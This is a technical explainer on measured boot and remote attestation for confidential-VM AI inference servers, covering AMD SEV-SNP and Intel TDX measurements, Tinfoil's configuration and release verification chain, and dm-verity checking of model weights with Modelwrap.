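# Measured boot chains for AI inference servers: checks on firmware, kernel, configuration and model volumes, and how they fail

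## How a measured boot chain works and what it is meant to prove

A measured boot chain lets a remote party check which software a computer started. It relies on cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of data that change completely if even one bit of the data changes. At each step, code that is already running hashes the next piece of software before handing control to it, and stores the hash where later software cannot erase it. A hash that a system records before it uses the code or data is called a measurement. The processor signs the stored measurements on request, and the remote party compares them with the hashes of the software that ought to be there.

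Measured boot now protects some AI inference servers, the machines that run a trained model on people's prompts. Suppose a user sends a medical question to such a server. The publisher, which releases the software and the model weights, promises that the server runs a particular program that keeps no logs. The user sees only a network connection and the returned text. Whoever controls the machine could run a modified program that copies every prompt, and the user would see the same replies.

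A confidential VM is a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the rest of the computer. The virtual machine is called the guest. The physical server and its hypervisor, the software that creates and schedules guests, make up the host. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX. In *Confidential VMs Explained*, Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues (2024) assume the attacker controls the server's boot firmware, its operating system, the hypervisor, the attached devices, and every input that reaches the guest from outside. They leave fault injection, side channels and denial of service out of scope, and the user still has to trust the chip maker.

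Encryption stops the host from reading the guest's memory, but the host still chooses what is initially loaded into that memory. It could load its own logging program, and encryption would protect that program too. *Securing Linux VM boot with AMD SEV measurement*, a 2021 talk by IBM engineers Murik and Franke about the older SEV technology, describes an owner who "has no idea what's running in the guest".

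### Refusing code and recording code

In secure boot, also known as verified boot, the firmware checks a signature on the boot loader or kernel and runs only what an approved key has signed. A signature stays valid on every file that the key ever signed, so even when secure boot works perfectly, a remote user learns only that the server runs something the publisher approved at some point. That could be last year's release with a known security hole, or a signed internal build with logging switched on.

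The remote user also cannot tell whether the check took place. The security engineer Matthew Garrett, writing as mjg59 (2023), points out in *Roots of Trust are difficult* that processors generally leave the factory with verification off, since each system maker installs its own keys later. The user cannot rely on the operating system to report whether verification was on, because a compromised operating system can return any answer. Garrett considers the problem basically impossible to solve with verified boot alone.

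Measured boot records the components a machine loads but does not block them. Each stage hashes the next component and the settings that matter for security, and sends the hashes to storage that the operating system cannot rewrite. A bad kernel may still start, but its hash is already in the record by then, and someone outside the machine can evaluate it.

The record must begin before any code runs that an attacker could have replaced, and it must also show when verification is off. If a chip records "verification on" but records nothing when verification is off, replaced firmware can write the "verification on" entry itself. mjg59 found that Intel's Boot Guard met this standard, and found no public evidence in 2023 that AMD's Platform Secure Boot did. Both features apply to the physical server's firmware, which a confidential VM does not trust, but the same rule applies when a guest starts.

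A designer can use both methods. Intel's design guide for TDX guest firmware (2023) builds on UEFI Secure Boot, the standard form of signature checking on PCs, and adds a measured launch.

### The extend operation

A boot involves many components, and the hardware has few places to keep hashes. So the hardware folds each new hash into a running value:

`R_new = H(R_old || H(component))`

Here H is the hash function, usually SHA-384 in the systems below, and `||` joins two strings end to end. R is a register that starts from a known value, typically zero. Software can extend the register any number of times, but short of a restart it has no command to set the register to a chosen value. Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, describe the operation for the TPM, the security chip in which PCs keep such registers. They explain that the operation uses a hash because a hash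 works in only one direction, so nobody can take a measurement back out.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy rule with the same structure. The rule multiplies the register's old value by 3, adds the component's fingerprint, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The firmware has fingerprint 12, the kernel 45 and the settings file 78, and the register starts at 0.

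| Boot | After 1st component | After 2nd | After 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware, kernel, settings | 12 | 81 | 30 |
| Same order, kernel altered (46 instead of 45) | 12 | 82 | 33 |
| Firmware, settings, kernel | 12 | 17 | 96 |

The altered kernel changes the final value from 30 to 33. The same three components in a different order give 96. A verifier, the party or program that compares the values, needs only the correct final value, 30.

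Under the toy rule, an attacker can calculate which fingerprint will bring the register to a chosen value. Suppose the attacker has started the altered kernel and the register stands at 82. Three times 82 is 246, so a settings file with fingerprint 75 brings the sum to 321, which returns the register to 30. With SHA-384, nobody knows how to work backwards to the fingerprint needed, and trial and error would take about 2^384 attempts.

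The final value of a register does not show which measurements produced it, so systems with registers usually also keep an event log that lists the measurements in order. The log does not need separate protection, because the verifier replays it and compares the result with the signed register value. If the two differ, the log cannot be trusted.

### Measured direct boot on AMD SEV-SNP

AMD applies the extend idea to memory pages. The launch digest is a hash over the guest's initial memory. The chip's security processor, a separate core that runs AMD's closed firmware, computes it before the guest runs. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the digest starts at zero. For each 4 KB page that the host inserts, the security processor fills in a 112-byte record with the current digest, a SHA-384 hash of the page's contents, the page's type, its access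 permissions and its address inside the guest. The SHA-384 hash of this record becomes the new digest. Moving a page to another address therefore changes the result even if the page's contents stay the same.

A guest's initial memory holds little besides the boot firmware, often a build of the open-source OVMF. The rest of the software is loaded later, and Murik and Franke found that this left Linux guests on the older SEV open to attack. The host program QEMU, which creates the guest's virtual hardware, can start a kernel without a boot loader. It passes the guest the kernel, the initrd (a small file system that the kernel uses before it mounts the real one) and the kernel command line (a text string of settings). The processor measured OVMF but none of these three. A host could therefore pass a malicious kernel, and OVMF would start it after the owner saw the correct measurement for OVMF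 and gave approval.

Measured direct boot closes the gap by putting the hashes of those three files into the memory that the processor measures. On SEV-SNP, it works as follows.

1. QEMU computes a SHA-256 hash of the kernel, the initrd and the command line, and writes the hashes into a table at a spot that the OVMF build reserves for it.
2. QEMU asks the security processor to begin a launch. The security processor sets the digest to zero and binds the guest to a policy, a set of flags that says, for example, whether the host may use debugging commands on it.
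3. QEMU inserts the initial pages: OVMF, the page with the hash table, the starting register state of each virtual CPU and a few special pages. The security processor extends the digest with each page and encrypts the page with the guest's key.
4. QEMU closes the launch. The digest is now final, and the guest begins to execute OVMF.
5. OVMF reads the real kernel, initrd and command line from the host through a QEMU interface named fw_cfg, and hashes what it received.
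6. If a hash differs from the table, OVMF halts. Otherwise it jumps to the kernel.

The table with three entries takes up 168 bytes, but the files it covers can be much larger. *AMD SEV-SNP Expected Launch Measurement Verification*, Aleksander's guide for customers of a hosting company, uses a 17 MB kernel and a 63 MB initrd. Hashing these on the slow security processor would delay every launch, so the guest's ordinary processor cores do it instead. Aleksander packs the kernel, initrd and command line into a single file, a unified kernel image, which needs only one hash. On SNP, the security processor measures whole pages, so the table gets its own page. QEMU's *i386/sev*, the change that brought the method to SNP, fills the rest of that page with zeros.

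Murik and Franke describe three attacks a hostile host might try. It can supply a wrong kernel along with that kernel's true hash, but this changes the hash table and therefore the digest. It can replace OVMF with a version that skips the hash comparison, which also changes the digest because OVMF is part of the measured memory. Or it can put the expected hashes in the table and send a different kernel through fw_cfg. The digest is then correct, but OVMF refuses to load the kernel because its hash doesn't match the one in the table.

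In the last case, AMD's hardware does little of the checking, and its security processor never reads the kernel. A matching digest is evidence about the kernel only because it identifies the exact bytes of OVMF, and because OVMF's source code shows that it compares hashes and halts if they don't match. After the first stage, every check is done by software that an earlier stage measured or checked, so each check is only as reliable as that software's code. The kernel command line can extend the chain further, for instance with a root hash that lets the kernel check each block it reads from a disk (dm-verity).

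Measured boot also depends on which OVMF build the host uses. The hosting company VPSBG ships a separate build for measured boot because the ordinary one from the Proxmox virtualisation package has no reserved area for the table. According to QEMU's *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)*, owners should build the firmware without a store for saved settings, because the processor does not measure that store and a host could use it to change the firmware's behaviour.

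Some pages enter the guest without a hash of their contents. For pages that AMD labels "unmeasured", and for two special pages called the secrets page and the CPUID page, the record holds zeros in place of the content hash. The digest therefore shows only that such a page exists and where it is. The security processor fills the secrets page with keys for communicating with the guest. The host describes the processor's features in the CPUID page, and the security processor checks most of these values for safety instead of measuring them. Aleksander counts both special pages as measured, which is true of their presence but not their contents.

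The method has drawbacks. The host can read the kernel, initrd and command line, so they must not contain secrets. Changing any of the three, even by adding a single setting, changes the digest, so the publisher must announce a new expected value.

### Registers that grow during the boot

In Intel's TDX, the job that AMD gives to its security processor is done by the TDX module, Intel software that runs in a protected processor mode. The module keeps one fixed register, MRTD, for the guest's initial contents, and four run-time registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, which software inside the guest can extend during boot. In the Linux kernel's interface (2025), MRTD is read-only, but a program may write 48 bytes to an RTMR, which extends the register instead of overwriting it.

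In practice, the boot firmware is measured into MRTD and the later stages into the RTMRs. The firmware hashes the next component, extends a register with the hash and only then starts the component, so a malicious kernel's hash is recorded before the kernel runs. Malicious firmware, however, could extend the registers with the hashes of a kernel that it never started. A verifier detects such firmware by checking MRTD, so it can't trust the RTMR values until MRTD matches the expected value.

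AMD's reports have no run-time registers. Under measured direct boot, the digest covers a fixed list of what may start, and the guest stops if the host delivers anything else. A TDX guest can start many different kernels, and the verifier identifies which one started by interpreting four registers and a log. This suits operators who update often or let the guest choose its own kernel, but it is more work for the verifier than comparing one number.

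A virtual TPM offers run-time registers on either make of processor. It is a software imitation of the TPM chip, with the same extend operation and signed read-outs, and much existing boot software supports it. In ordinary clouds the hypervisor runs the virtual TPM, which Misono and colleagues call inappropriate for confidential VMs because the guest is not supposed to trust the hypervisor. An operator who controls the virtual TPM can have it sign any values they choose. AMD's design allows the virtual TPM to run inside the guest's encrypted memory instead, at a higher privilege level than the guest's own kernel, so that the launch digest can cover the virtual TPM as well.

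Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes both kinds of evidence. Google manages the virtual TPM software, which reports on the boot loader and the integrity of the kernel. AMD's security processor signs a report on the hardware and firmware environment. A customer who wants to know which kernel started in an SEV-SNP guest therefore relies on software that Google runs, which is fine if the customer trusts Google and is worried only about outside attackers. For TDX guests, Google measures the firmware into MRTD and the rest of the boot chain into the RTMRs, so the hardware-backed evidence covers the whole boot chain. Customers can also extend RTMR3 with measurements of their own programs.

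### Reports and the values to compare them with

An attestation report is a statement of the measurements, signed by a key held in the processor. On AMD, the security processor makes the report and signs it with a key specific to the chip and its patch level, meaning the version numbers of its firmware and microcode. On TDX, the module makes the report, and the Quoting Enclave, a separate Intel program on the same server, signs it. Certificates from AMD or Intel let the verifier confirm that the signing key belongs to a real chip.

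A genuine report does not by itself prove that the user is connected to the machine it describes. An operator could run one server that passes the checks, collect its report and show it to users whose prompts go somewhere else. To prevent this, AMD lets the guest put 512 bits of its choice into the report, enough for a 256-bit random number from the user and a 256-bit hash of the guest's public encryption key. The random number shows that the report is fresh. If the user encrypts the prompt to that key, only the guest described in the report can read it.

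The guest can request a report at any time, but the launch digest in it always describes the launch. Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025), in *Full Trust Alchemist*, write that hardware measurements usually cover only the firmware, or the firmware, kernel, initrd and command line under measured direct boot. These measurements often miss the programs and settings that the guest loads afterwards, which the paper calls a blind spot. Run-time registers can cover these programs and settings, but only if somebody uses the registers to record them. Asadujjaman, Pontes and colleagues, in *Securing Confidential VMs in Public Clouds*, examined the TDX guests of Google, Microsoft's Azure and Alibaba in 2024 and found that none of the three measured applications into any register, so a guest whose disk image held a program named "SpyWare" would have passed attestation.

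To judge a report, the verifier needs reference values, which are the measurements it expects to see. For an AMD guest, it can compute the digest in advance on a machine it trusts. Aleksander does this with sev-snp-measure, an open-source tool that takes the OVMF file, the kernel image, the processor model and the number of virtual CPUs. The processor model and CPU count affect the digest because the initial memory includes each virtual CPU's starting state, so the same software has a different digest on two virtual CPUs than on one. The host supplies OVMF in this example, and customers get at least three days' notice before it changes because an update invalidates every reference value they have computed.

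For register-based systems, Asadujjaman and colleagues describe a longer procedure in which the verifier lists the components from the event log, obtains the source code and build settings of each, builds them, and replays the hashes in order. (Their worked example omits the register's starting value, so a verifier who followed it exactly would never get a match.) None of the three clouds published enough information for a customer to follow this procedure. For TDX, a customer would need the build date, build number and update version of the TDX module, which the clouds neither published nor let the guest query. Such a customer can only accept a reference value on the provider's word, or record the value on one day and watch for changes. In *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report*, Glaze (2024) proposes a standard format for publishing reference values, to make their exchange less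 haphazard.

A reference value alone doesn't show whether the software behind it copies prompts. To find out, someone has to read the source code and then confirm that it produces that value. A reproducible build makes this confirmation possible because anyone can repeat it and get the same bytes, and so the same measurement. Ordinary builds fail at this for reasons such as a timestamp or machine name ending up in the output file. Aleksander turns on an option that leaves such data out of the kernel image, and VPSBG tells customers how to rebuild its firmware. Reading the source code is harder. Misono and colleagues note that the trusted software of a confidential VM typically runs to millions of lines because it includes a whole operating system. A matching hash also doesn't show that this code is free of bugs.

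A dishonest publisher could still prepare a special build for one person, give that person's app the correct reference value for the build, and pass every check described so far. A transparency log is meant to make this risky. The publisher adds the hash of every release to this public record and cannot remove one unnoticed. The user's app accepts a measurement only if the log contains it, so the special build either fails the check or appears in the log, where a researcher can ask which source code it came from. The log does not prevent the attack if no one reads it, or if its operator can show one version to the target and another to everyone else.

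### What has to hold for a match to mean anything

Every input that can change the guest's behaviour needs either a measurement or a check that makes a hostile value harmless. These inputs include more than the files in the boot chain. Misono and colleagues name device data, interrupts, the results of certain processor instructions and the ACPI tables, in which the host describes the hardware to the guest. They also reviewed the published vulnerabilities in SEV-SNP and TDX and attributed 39% to faulty validation.

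Each stage has to check the next one before running it, and a failed check has to stop the boot (failing closed). Stopping matters more in some designs than in others. If the firmware records the kernel's hash in a TDX register, the remote verifier can detect a wrong kernel even if the guest keeps booting. If the guest does the comparison internally, as with OVMF and its table, the result never reaches the report. If that firmware only printed a warning and continued, the user would receive a correct digest even though the guest was running an attacker's kernel.

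A valid signature on an SEV-SNP report shows only that some AMD chip started some guest, so the verifier also has to check the relevant properties in the report. Asadujjaman and colleagues count forty properties, including the launch digest, and several of them contain smaller fields. A program that checks the signature and the digest but ignores the debugging flag in the policy can accept a guest whose memory the host is free to read.

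The signing hardware must also be trustworthy. The whole chain depends on a few programs that the chip makers supply, including AMD's security processor firmware and Intel's TDX module, and Misono and colleagues traced 54% of the published vulnerabilities to firmware at this level. Someone who extracts a signing key can produce a valid report for any measurement, even for a server that never ran the software.

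## Tinfoil: from boot firmware to the configuration file

Tinfoil runs open-weight language models in confidential VMs on AMD and Intel servers. For each model, it keeps a public repository with a configuration file, `tinfoil-config.yml`. The file specifies the model's weights, the guest image version, the processors, memory and GPUs to allocate, and the containers to run. If every link in the boot chain is sound, a user can trace the chip's signed report back to that file.

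### The boot, step by step

Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* gives the order of steps in a guest's startup. The table adds what performs each check on an AMD server, assuming measured direct boot.

| Step | Who checks | Expected value | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVMF starts | The security processor hashes it, and the client compares | Published launch digest | The guest runs, but the client refuses to connect |
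| Kernel, initrd and command line load | OVMF | Hashes in the measured table | OVMF halts |
| Guest reads `tinfoil-config.yml` | Tinfoil's boot program | SHA-256 hash on the kernel command line | The boot must stop for the check to count |
| GPUs attach | NVIDIA's `nvattest` tool, running in the guest | Signed evidence of confidential mode | The boot aborts |
| Model volumes mount | The kernel, through dm-verity | Root hash in the config file | The guest rejects the volume or the read fails |
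| Containers and proxy start | The container software | Image digests in the config file | The image does not load |

The firmware is a pinned build from Tinfoil's own copy of the OVMF source code, and Tinfoil logs each build publicly. If the host substitutes different firmware, nothing on the server rejects it. The guest runs with the wrong launch digest, and only the client detects the substitution, by comparing that digest with the expected one.

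Once the kernel is running, a program in the guest image hashes the `tinfoil-config.yml` on disk and compares the result with the hash on the kernel command line. Tinfoil states that a failed GPU check aborts the boot, but doesn't say what happens if the config hashes don't match. A mismatch must also stop the boot for the check to protect clients, because the attestation report doesn't include the result of this comparison or of OVMF's. An auditor can read the program's public source code to find out what it does, but a client can't learn this from the report alone.

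The config file holds a root hash for each model volume. A blog post on the method (Tinfoil, 2026) instead describes passing this root hash directly on the kernel command line. The launch digest commits to the weights either way, but the config file method also depends on the boot program doing its comparison correctly.

Last, the guest starts the containers and a reverse proxy, which receives users' encrypted connections and serves the attestation report. Tinfoil's *Configuration reference* requires a SHA-256 digest for every container image, because a version tag such as `latest` can later point to different contents.

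### How much of this the processor measures

On AMD, the security processor hashes only OVMF and the table of expected hashes, and OVMF checks the rest. The processor finishes hashing before the guest executes its first instruction, and Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* notes that it has a single launch measurement register. Tinfoil's statement that "the CPU measures each stage of the boot process" therefore overstates the processor's role on AMD.

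Tinfoil also describes the kernel and initrd as loading from the guest's root file system, the disk that holds its operating system. Under direct boot, QEMU instead passes both in from the host, and the initrd later mounts that disk.

The wording fits Intel somewhat better than AMD. This matters for Tinfoil's users because a single request can pass through both kinds of chip. *Tinfoil Verification*, the documentation of an independent checking tool, lists model servers on Intel TDX and routers on AMD. *TDX and Guest Images*, from COCOON, another network of confidential AI servers, lists the Intel register that holds each component's hash: MRTD for the firmware, RTMR1 for the kernel, and RTMR2 for the initrd and command line. The hardware protects all these registers, but the TDX module computes only the firmware's hash. The firmware measures the kernel, and the kernel's start-up code measures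 the initrd and command line.

Tinfoil's *Attestation document specifications* lists the fourth run-time register, RTMR3, as empty. Tinfoil could have used it to record the config file or the containers. On either make of chip, the report contains no separate record of the config check, the GPU check or the container start. A client infers that these steps took place from the measured code that was supposed to perform them.

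The same specifications define a combined format for reference values that covers both makes of processor. For Intel, it contains only RTMR1 and RTMR2, which a client can't trust until MRTD also matches. Tinfoil has a separate format for platform-specific measurements such as MRTD, and a full check on Intel uses both formats.

### Binding the root file system, as Confer does

Tinfoil's boot program is part of the guest image, so something has to check the image's disk before the program runs. Mounting the disk read-only stops the guest from writing to it, but the host can still change its contents. The checks on the config file and everything after it depend on this disk check, which has no separate entry in Tinfoil's list of boot steps.

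Confer, an AI chat service, also runs its models in confidential VMs. openinertia's *Confer Image*, a public copy of the project's build files, describes a guest image that contains Ubuntu, NVIDIA's drivers, the inference server vLLM and Confer's own proxy. The build computes a dm-verity root hash over this whole file system and puts it on the kernel command line. The processor's measurement covers the command line, so changing one byte of vLLM changes the root hash, the command line and the measurement. COCOON also puts its root file system's hash on the kernel command line.

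Confer's design needs fewer separate checks. Once the initrd has set up dm-verity with the right hash, the kernel checks every block of the operating system and the inference server as it reads them, so no later program has to compare a settings file or an image digest. However, changing the inference server means building a new image, whereas Tinfoil can keep one guest image for many models and change a line of the config file. An auditor may also prefer Tinfoil's approach, since two releases can differ by one readable line. The auditor would have to rebuild two Confer images to explain why their hashes differ. Model weights are not on the list of what Confer's image includes, so they would need a separate commitment.

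Neither design hides the guest image from the host. *SNPGuard* (2024), a set of open-source tools for booting SEV-SNP guests, distinguishes images that need only integrity protection from images with an encrypted root file system. Both companies publish their images' contents, so integrity protection is enough, and the guest can boot without first receiving a decryption key.

### From a commit to a client's comparison

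To release a new version, Tinfoil commits the config file to the model's public repository and pushes a version tag. The tag starts a workflow on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running build scripts. The workflow builds the guest image and computes the measurements that a correct server will report. It can do this without an AMD server because virtee's *sev-snp-measure*, the tool from Aleksander's guide, can compute an AMD digest on any machine.

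The workflow then signs the measurements through Sigstore, a public service that issues short-lived signing certificates and keeps a transparency log. Tinfoil holds no permanent signing key that someone could steal. Sigstore's certificate authority endorses a key for the workflow run, and the signature is in effect GitHub's assurance that a genuine run built the result from a particular version of the code (Dai, 2026, *Supply Chain Security*). Tinfoil publishes the signed measurements as a file called a Sigstore bundle.

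Tinfoil's client library, its SDK, does the following on each connection:

1. It fetches the attestation report and follows the certificates back to a root certificate from the chip maker, which is built into the SDK.
2. It fetches the Sigstore bundle and checks that the signature belongs to the expected repository.
3. It compares the measurements in the two.
4. It opens an encrypted TLS connection and confirms that the server's public key matches the one in the report.

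In the last step, the SDK pins the key, meaning that it accepts only this key for the connection. The guest generates the key pair when it boots, and the private half stays in its encrypted memory. A second key pair serves browsers, which can't pin TLS keys and instead encrypt the body of each message. In the current version of the report, a 32-byte fingerprint of the first public key and the 32 bytes of the second fill all 512 bits that AMD leaves for the guest's own data, so there is no room for a random number from the user. An operator still gains nothing by replaying an old report, because only the guest with the matching private key can complete the connection.

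The SDK may fetch the report, certificates and bundle through caching proxies that Tinfoil operates. Tinfoil points out that these proxies can withhold material but can't forge it, since the SDK checks every signature itself.

### One changed line

A provider can save money by shortening a model's context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. Tinfoil says users of ordinary services can't detect this. The `command` field in Tinfoil's config file holds the arguments for vLLM, including the context length. Suppose the released file allows 131,072 tokens (units of text) and the host wants 32,768.

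If the host edits only the configuration file, the file's hash no longer matches the one on the kernel command line, and the boot program should stop. If the host also puts the new hash on the command line, the boot program's check passes, but OVMF halts if the table in measured memory still holds the old command line's hash. If the host updates the table too, the guest boots normally with a different launch digest, and the SDK reports a mismatch and sends no prompt.

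Suppose instead that Tinfoil makes the change and tags a release. The workflow computes the new digest and logs it. Tinfoil restarts the server, the client fetches the new bundle, and the values match. The user connects without a warning, though anyone who reads the repository can see the changed line. A new container image goes through the same process because its digest is also a line in the file. Changing the number of processors alters the AMD digest through both the config file's hash and the starting state of each virtual CPU.

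A user who wants to approve each version can pin a release. Tinfoil offers this as a beta feature in its command-line tool and its newer Go verifier. The user specifies a version tag, the digest of the release file, or both, and the verifier rejects any other release, including Tinfoil's own updates.

### What a user still has to trust

Without a pin, clients can accept a malicious release as readily as they accepted the shorter context window. Tinfoil says in its *Security and Privacy FAQ* that if a government tried to force it to ship a backdoor, the malicious image would either fail verification or be visible in the public log. In the second case, clients would accept the image and send it prompts until somebody read the log and raised the alarm. Dai acknowledges that the similar records Tinfoil publishes for its client software do "not inherently prevent any attacks".

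Tinfoil also claims in its FAQ that if an attacker took over a developer's GitHub account and changed the guest's code, verification would fail until clients upgraded to new expected measurements. This is true for clients that pin a release. But by default the SDK fetches the expected measurements on every connection, so a malicious release that went through the normal workflow would match them. Tinfoil mainly protects against such a release by making it hard to produce. It requires a second person to review each change, blocks the overwriting of version tags, and requires two-factor login.

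Old releases are a separate problem because their bundles remain genuine. The tool described in *Tinfoil Verification* looks up the latest release through a proxy that Tinfoil runs. That proxy could return last year's release instead, and Tinfoil could run it with its known security holes. Secure boot has the same weakness. Tinfoil's beta verifier reduces the problem by requiring a recent "freshness witness" for the release, at most seven days old by default, but it doesn't require the release to be the latest.

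GitHub and Sigstore issue the evidence used in the comparison. If someone tampers with the build, the workflow computes a correct measurement of the tampered image, signs it and logs it. Dai describes how this could happen. In March 2026, attackers gained access to the repository of `trivy-action`, a component that many projects use in their GitHub workflows, and moved its version tags to malicious code. Workflows that referred to the component by tag ran that code the next time they started. Tinfoil refers to such components by the hash of an exact version, which blocks this attack but does not protect against GitHub itself.

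An outsider can catch a tampered build by repeating it. Tinfoil acknowledges that the log proves which binary the workflow built, but that matching the binary to the published source requires a reproducible build. *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, a 2024 talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, calls remote attestation "worthless" without one. Tinfoil's guest image is reproducible byte for byte, but rebuilding it on every connection would be too slow, so most users depend on someone else having done it. *Attestable builds* (2025) proposes running the build inside confidential hardware, for projects that would struggle to make their builds reproducible. A chip's signature would then support the link from source to binary, but users would have to trust the chip maker for the build as well.

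Even an honest build of a public config file can permit things that users wouldn't want. Tinfoil also lets customers deploy their own programs with the same file format, and its *Configuration reference* includes a setting, `cvm_admin`, that gives a container control over the whole guest, including other programs' secrets. A server with `cvm_admin` set passes verification as long as the release includes that setting. The file can also name an environment variable without giving its value, which then comes from outside the measured file. If a program reads its logging level from such a variable, the operator can turn logging up without changing any measurement. The container image may also be private, so outsiders know its digest but can't inspect what it does. Someone has to read the config file to spot the first two problems, because the SDK's hash comparison doesn't detect them.

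Some applications call Tinfoil's web interface directly, without the SDK. They still reach the guest, but they skip the comparison and check nothing before sending the prompt. Each guest's TLS certificate contains a hash of its attestation report, and public logs record these certificates, so an investigator could in principle check afterwards what was running. Tinfoil provides no supported tool for this.

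### The router between the user and the model

When a user connects to Tinfoil's inference service, the SDK verifies a router, which runs in its own confidential VM. The router decrypts the prompt, chooses a server for the requested model and forwards the prompt over a new encrypted connection. The user's client never receives the model server's report, so the user relies on the router to check it.

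The router's check resembles the SDK's. The router verifies the model server's report, looks up the latest release of the model's repository, verifies the Sigstore bundle, compares the measurements and pins the server's TLS key. It repeats this periodically. The router has a compiled-in list that maps each model to its repository, so Tinfoil can't point a model at a different repository without releasing a new router with a new measurement. Tinfoil's unverified backend supplies only the addresses of candidate servers.

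The list fixes the repository but not the release. If Tinfoil tags a new release that shortens the context window in a model's config file, the router accepts it at the next check, and the router's measurement stays the same. A user who pins one release of the router has therefore not pinned the model server behind it.

The router publishes the repository, release tag and expected measurement for each model, along with the servers it has admitted, and each response identifies the server that produced it. This information is only as reliable as the router's code, because the router itself serves it. Checking a model server directly would remove that dependence, but Tinfoil restricts incoming connections to those servers, so a user outside its network may be unable to fetch the report. Anyone can still get the release, which consists of the config file, the expected measurements and the bundle,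 and verify it offline.

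## Modelwrap: checking model weights as they are read from disk

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. For large open models they take up hundreds of gigabytes, and the guest reads them from disk only after booting, so the launch digest can't cover them directly. A host could swap the weights on disk without changing the attestation report, as long as it left the firmware, kernel and settings alone. The host might save money by using a quantised copy, which stores each number in fewer bits and loses some accuracy. Tinfoil writes that people routinely see the same model score differently at different providers, though honest configuration mistakes can also lower quality.

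Putting the weights into memory before launch would be slow because AMD's security processor would have to hash the pages one after another, and Kimi K2, an open model of 554 GB, would fill about 135 million of them. Tinfoil's tool Modelwrap instead leaves the weights on disk. The launch digest commits to a single hash of all the weights and to the kernel code that rejects any data that doesn't match that hash. The digest still covers only the guest's state at launch, but a user who trusts that kernel code can work out which weights the guest can load later.

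### The hash tree

The kernel code is called dm-verity. Its original disk format comes from Chromium OS, and Android has used dm-verity to check the system partition of phones since 2013. Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* describes how it arranges hashes in a tree. It divides the disk into blocks, here of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one with SHA-256. Each hash is 32 bytes long, so 128 fit into a 4,096-byte hash block. dm-verity then hashes the hash blocks, packs those hashes into further hash blocks, and repeats until one block remains. The hash of that block is the root hash. The input to every hash also includes a salt, a fixed string that the builder of the tree chooses.

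For Kimi K2 the numbers come out as follows.

| Level | Number of 4,096-byte blocks |
|---|---|
| Weights | 135,253,907 |
| Hashes of the weights | 1,056,672 |
| Second level of hashes | 8,256 |
| Third level | 65 |
| Top block | 1 |

The four levels of hashes add up to 1,064,994 blocks, or 4.36 GB, which is 0.79% of the model's size. Tinfoil measured about 0.8% on models from 549 MB to 554 GB. The share hardly changes with size because each level is 1/128 as large as the one below it, and 1/128 + 1/128² + … comes to 1/127. (Tinfoil's post introduces hash trees with a simpler version that combines hashes in pairs. That version would need 28 levels here.)

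To check an ordinary hash of a 554 GB file, a program has to read the whole file. With a hash tree, the kernel can check any single block by reading at most four hash blocks, so it can check blocks as the model loads.

### From a Hugging Face commit to a root hash

Modelwrap builds the disk volume in these steps:

1. It downloads a model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, at a fixed commit, meaning one exact version of the model's repository. It compares the files with the checksums that Hugging Face supplies.
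2. It puts the files into a standard directory layout, so that two people who start from the same commit get the same input.
3. It writes them into an image in EROFS, a Linux file system for data that never changes. dm-verity needs a read-only file system, and Linux kernel documentation's *EROFS* recommends the format for security auditing because it is easy to parse.
4. It runs `veritysetup`, the usual tool for dm-verity, which computes the tree and the root hash. The image and the tree go into one file with the ending `.mpk`.

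The publisher then copies the root hash into `tinfoil-config.yml` and makes a release. To change the weights later, it prepares a new commit, replaces the values in the file and releases again.

An outsider can check a root hash only by rebuilding the volume from the same commit and getting the same bytes. Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026), the documentation of the tool's July release, lists several precautions that make this possible. The packing program runs in a container image fixed by its digest, with exact versions of the file system and disk tools. It sets the hash algorithm and block sizes explicitly, so a changed default can't alter the result. It also derives the salt from the model's name and commit, because a random salt would change the root hash on every run. Tinfoil's *Model weights* adds that each numbered "pack schema" permanently fixes one file layout, so old volumes stay reproducible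 after a new layout is introduced.

In the configuration file, the entry for Google's Gemma 4 31B has a `repo` line with the commit and an `mpk` line with three values: the root hash, the size of the data in bytes and an identifier. The size is 62,578,683,904 bytes, or exactly 15,277,999 blocks. The guest needs the size to find where the data ends and the hash tree begins. A dm-verity volume normally stores such details in a header, but the host controls the disk that holds this one. Tinfoil's July release therefore ignores the header, takes the size from the configuration file and works out the salt from the model's name and commit. The June release had no functions for this.

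Customers who deploy their own container can ask Tinfoil to pack a model on one of its GPU hosts and paste in the value it returns. If that host altered the weights before hashing them, the root hash would commit to the altered weights and every later check would pass. The commit on the `repo` line doesn't rule this out, since a dishonest packer could combine the named commit's salt with other files. To detect this, the customer has to run Modelwrap on another machine and compare root hashes. Anyone else can do the same for a public model if they have enough disk space for the download.

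### Two accounts of where the root hash goes

Tinfoil's February 2026 post describes the root hash as being directly on the kernel command line, while Tinfoil's later documentation describes it as being in the configuration file. The documentation is the better guide to the current system, because the post, which Tinfoil updated in June, also mentions near its end that the root hash appears in the configuration file.

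The post is also imprecise in telling readers to rebuild a public model and compare their root hash with the one in the attestation report, because the report contains no root hash. On AMD, the report contains a launch digest, and nobody can extract the root hash from it. Someone who has rebuilt the model should compare their root hash with the one in the configuration file, hash that file, and confirm that the result is on the command line used to compute the release's expected digest.

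### One altered block

Suppose the host changes one bit in data block 100,000,000 of Kimi K2, about 410 GB into the volume. The guest boots as usual, because nothing has read that block yet. While loading the model, the inference server vLLM eventually requests the part of the file that contains the changed block.

dm-verity fetches the block from the host's disk and hashes it. The expected hash is in hash block 781,250 of the lowest hash level, counting from zero. Before relying on that hash block, dm-verity checks it against an entry in block 6,103 of the second level. It checks block 6,103 against block 47 of the third level, block 47 against the top block, and the top block against the root hash. All of these match, since the host left the tree alone. The altered data block does not match its expected hash. In the kernel code that Biggers (2025), in *[PATCH 4/4] dm-verity*, modifies,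 the function that handles such a mismatch returns an input/output error unless it can recover the correct data. vLLM receives the error instead of the altered block.

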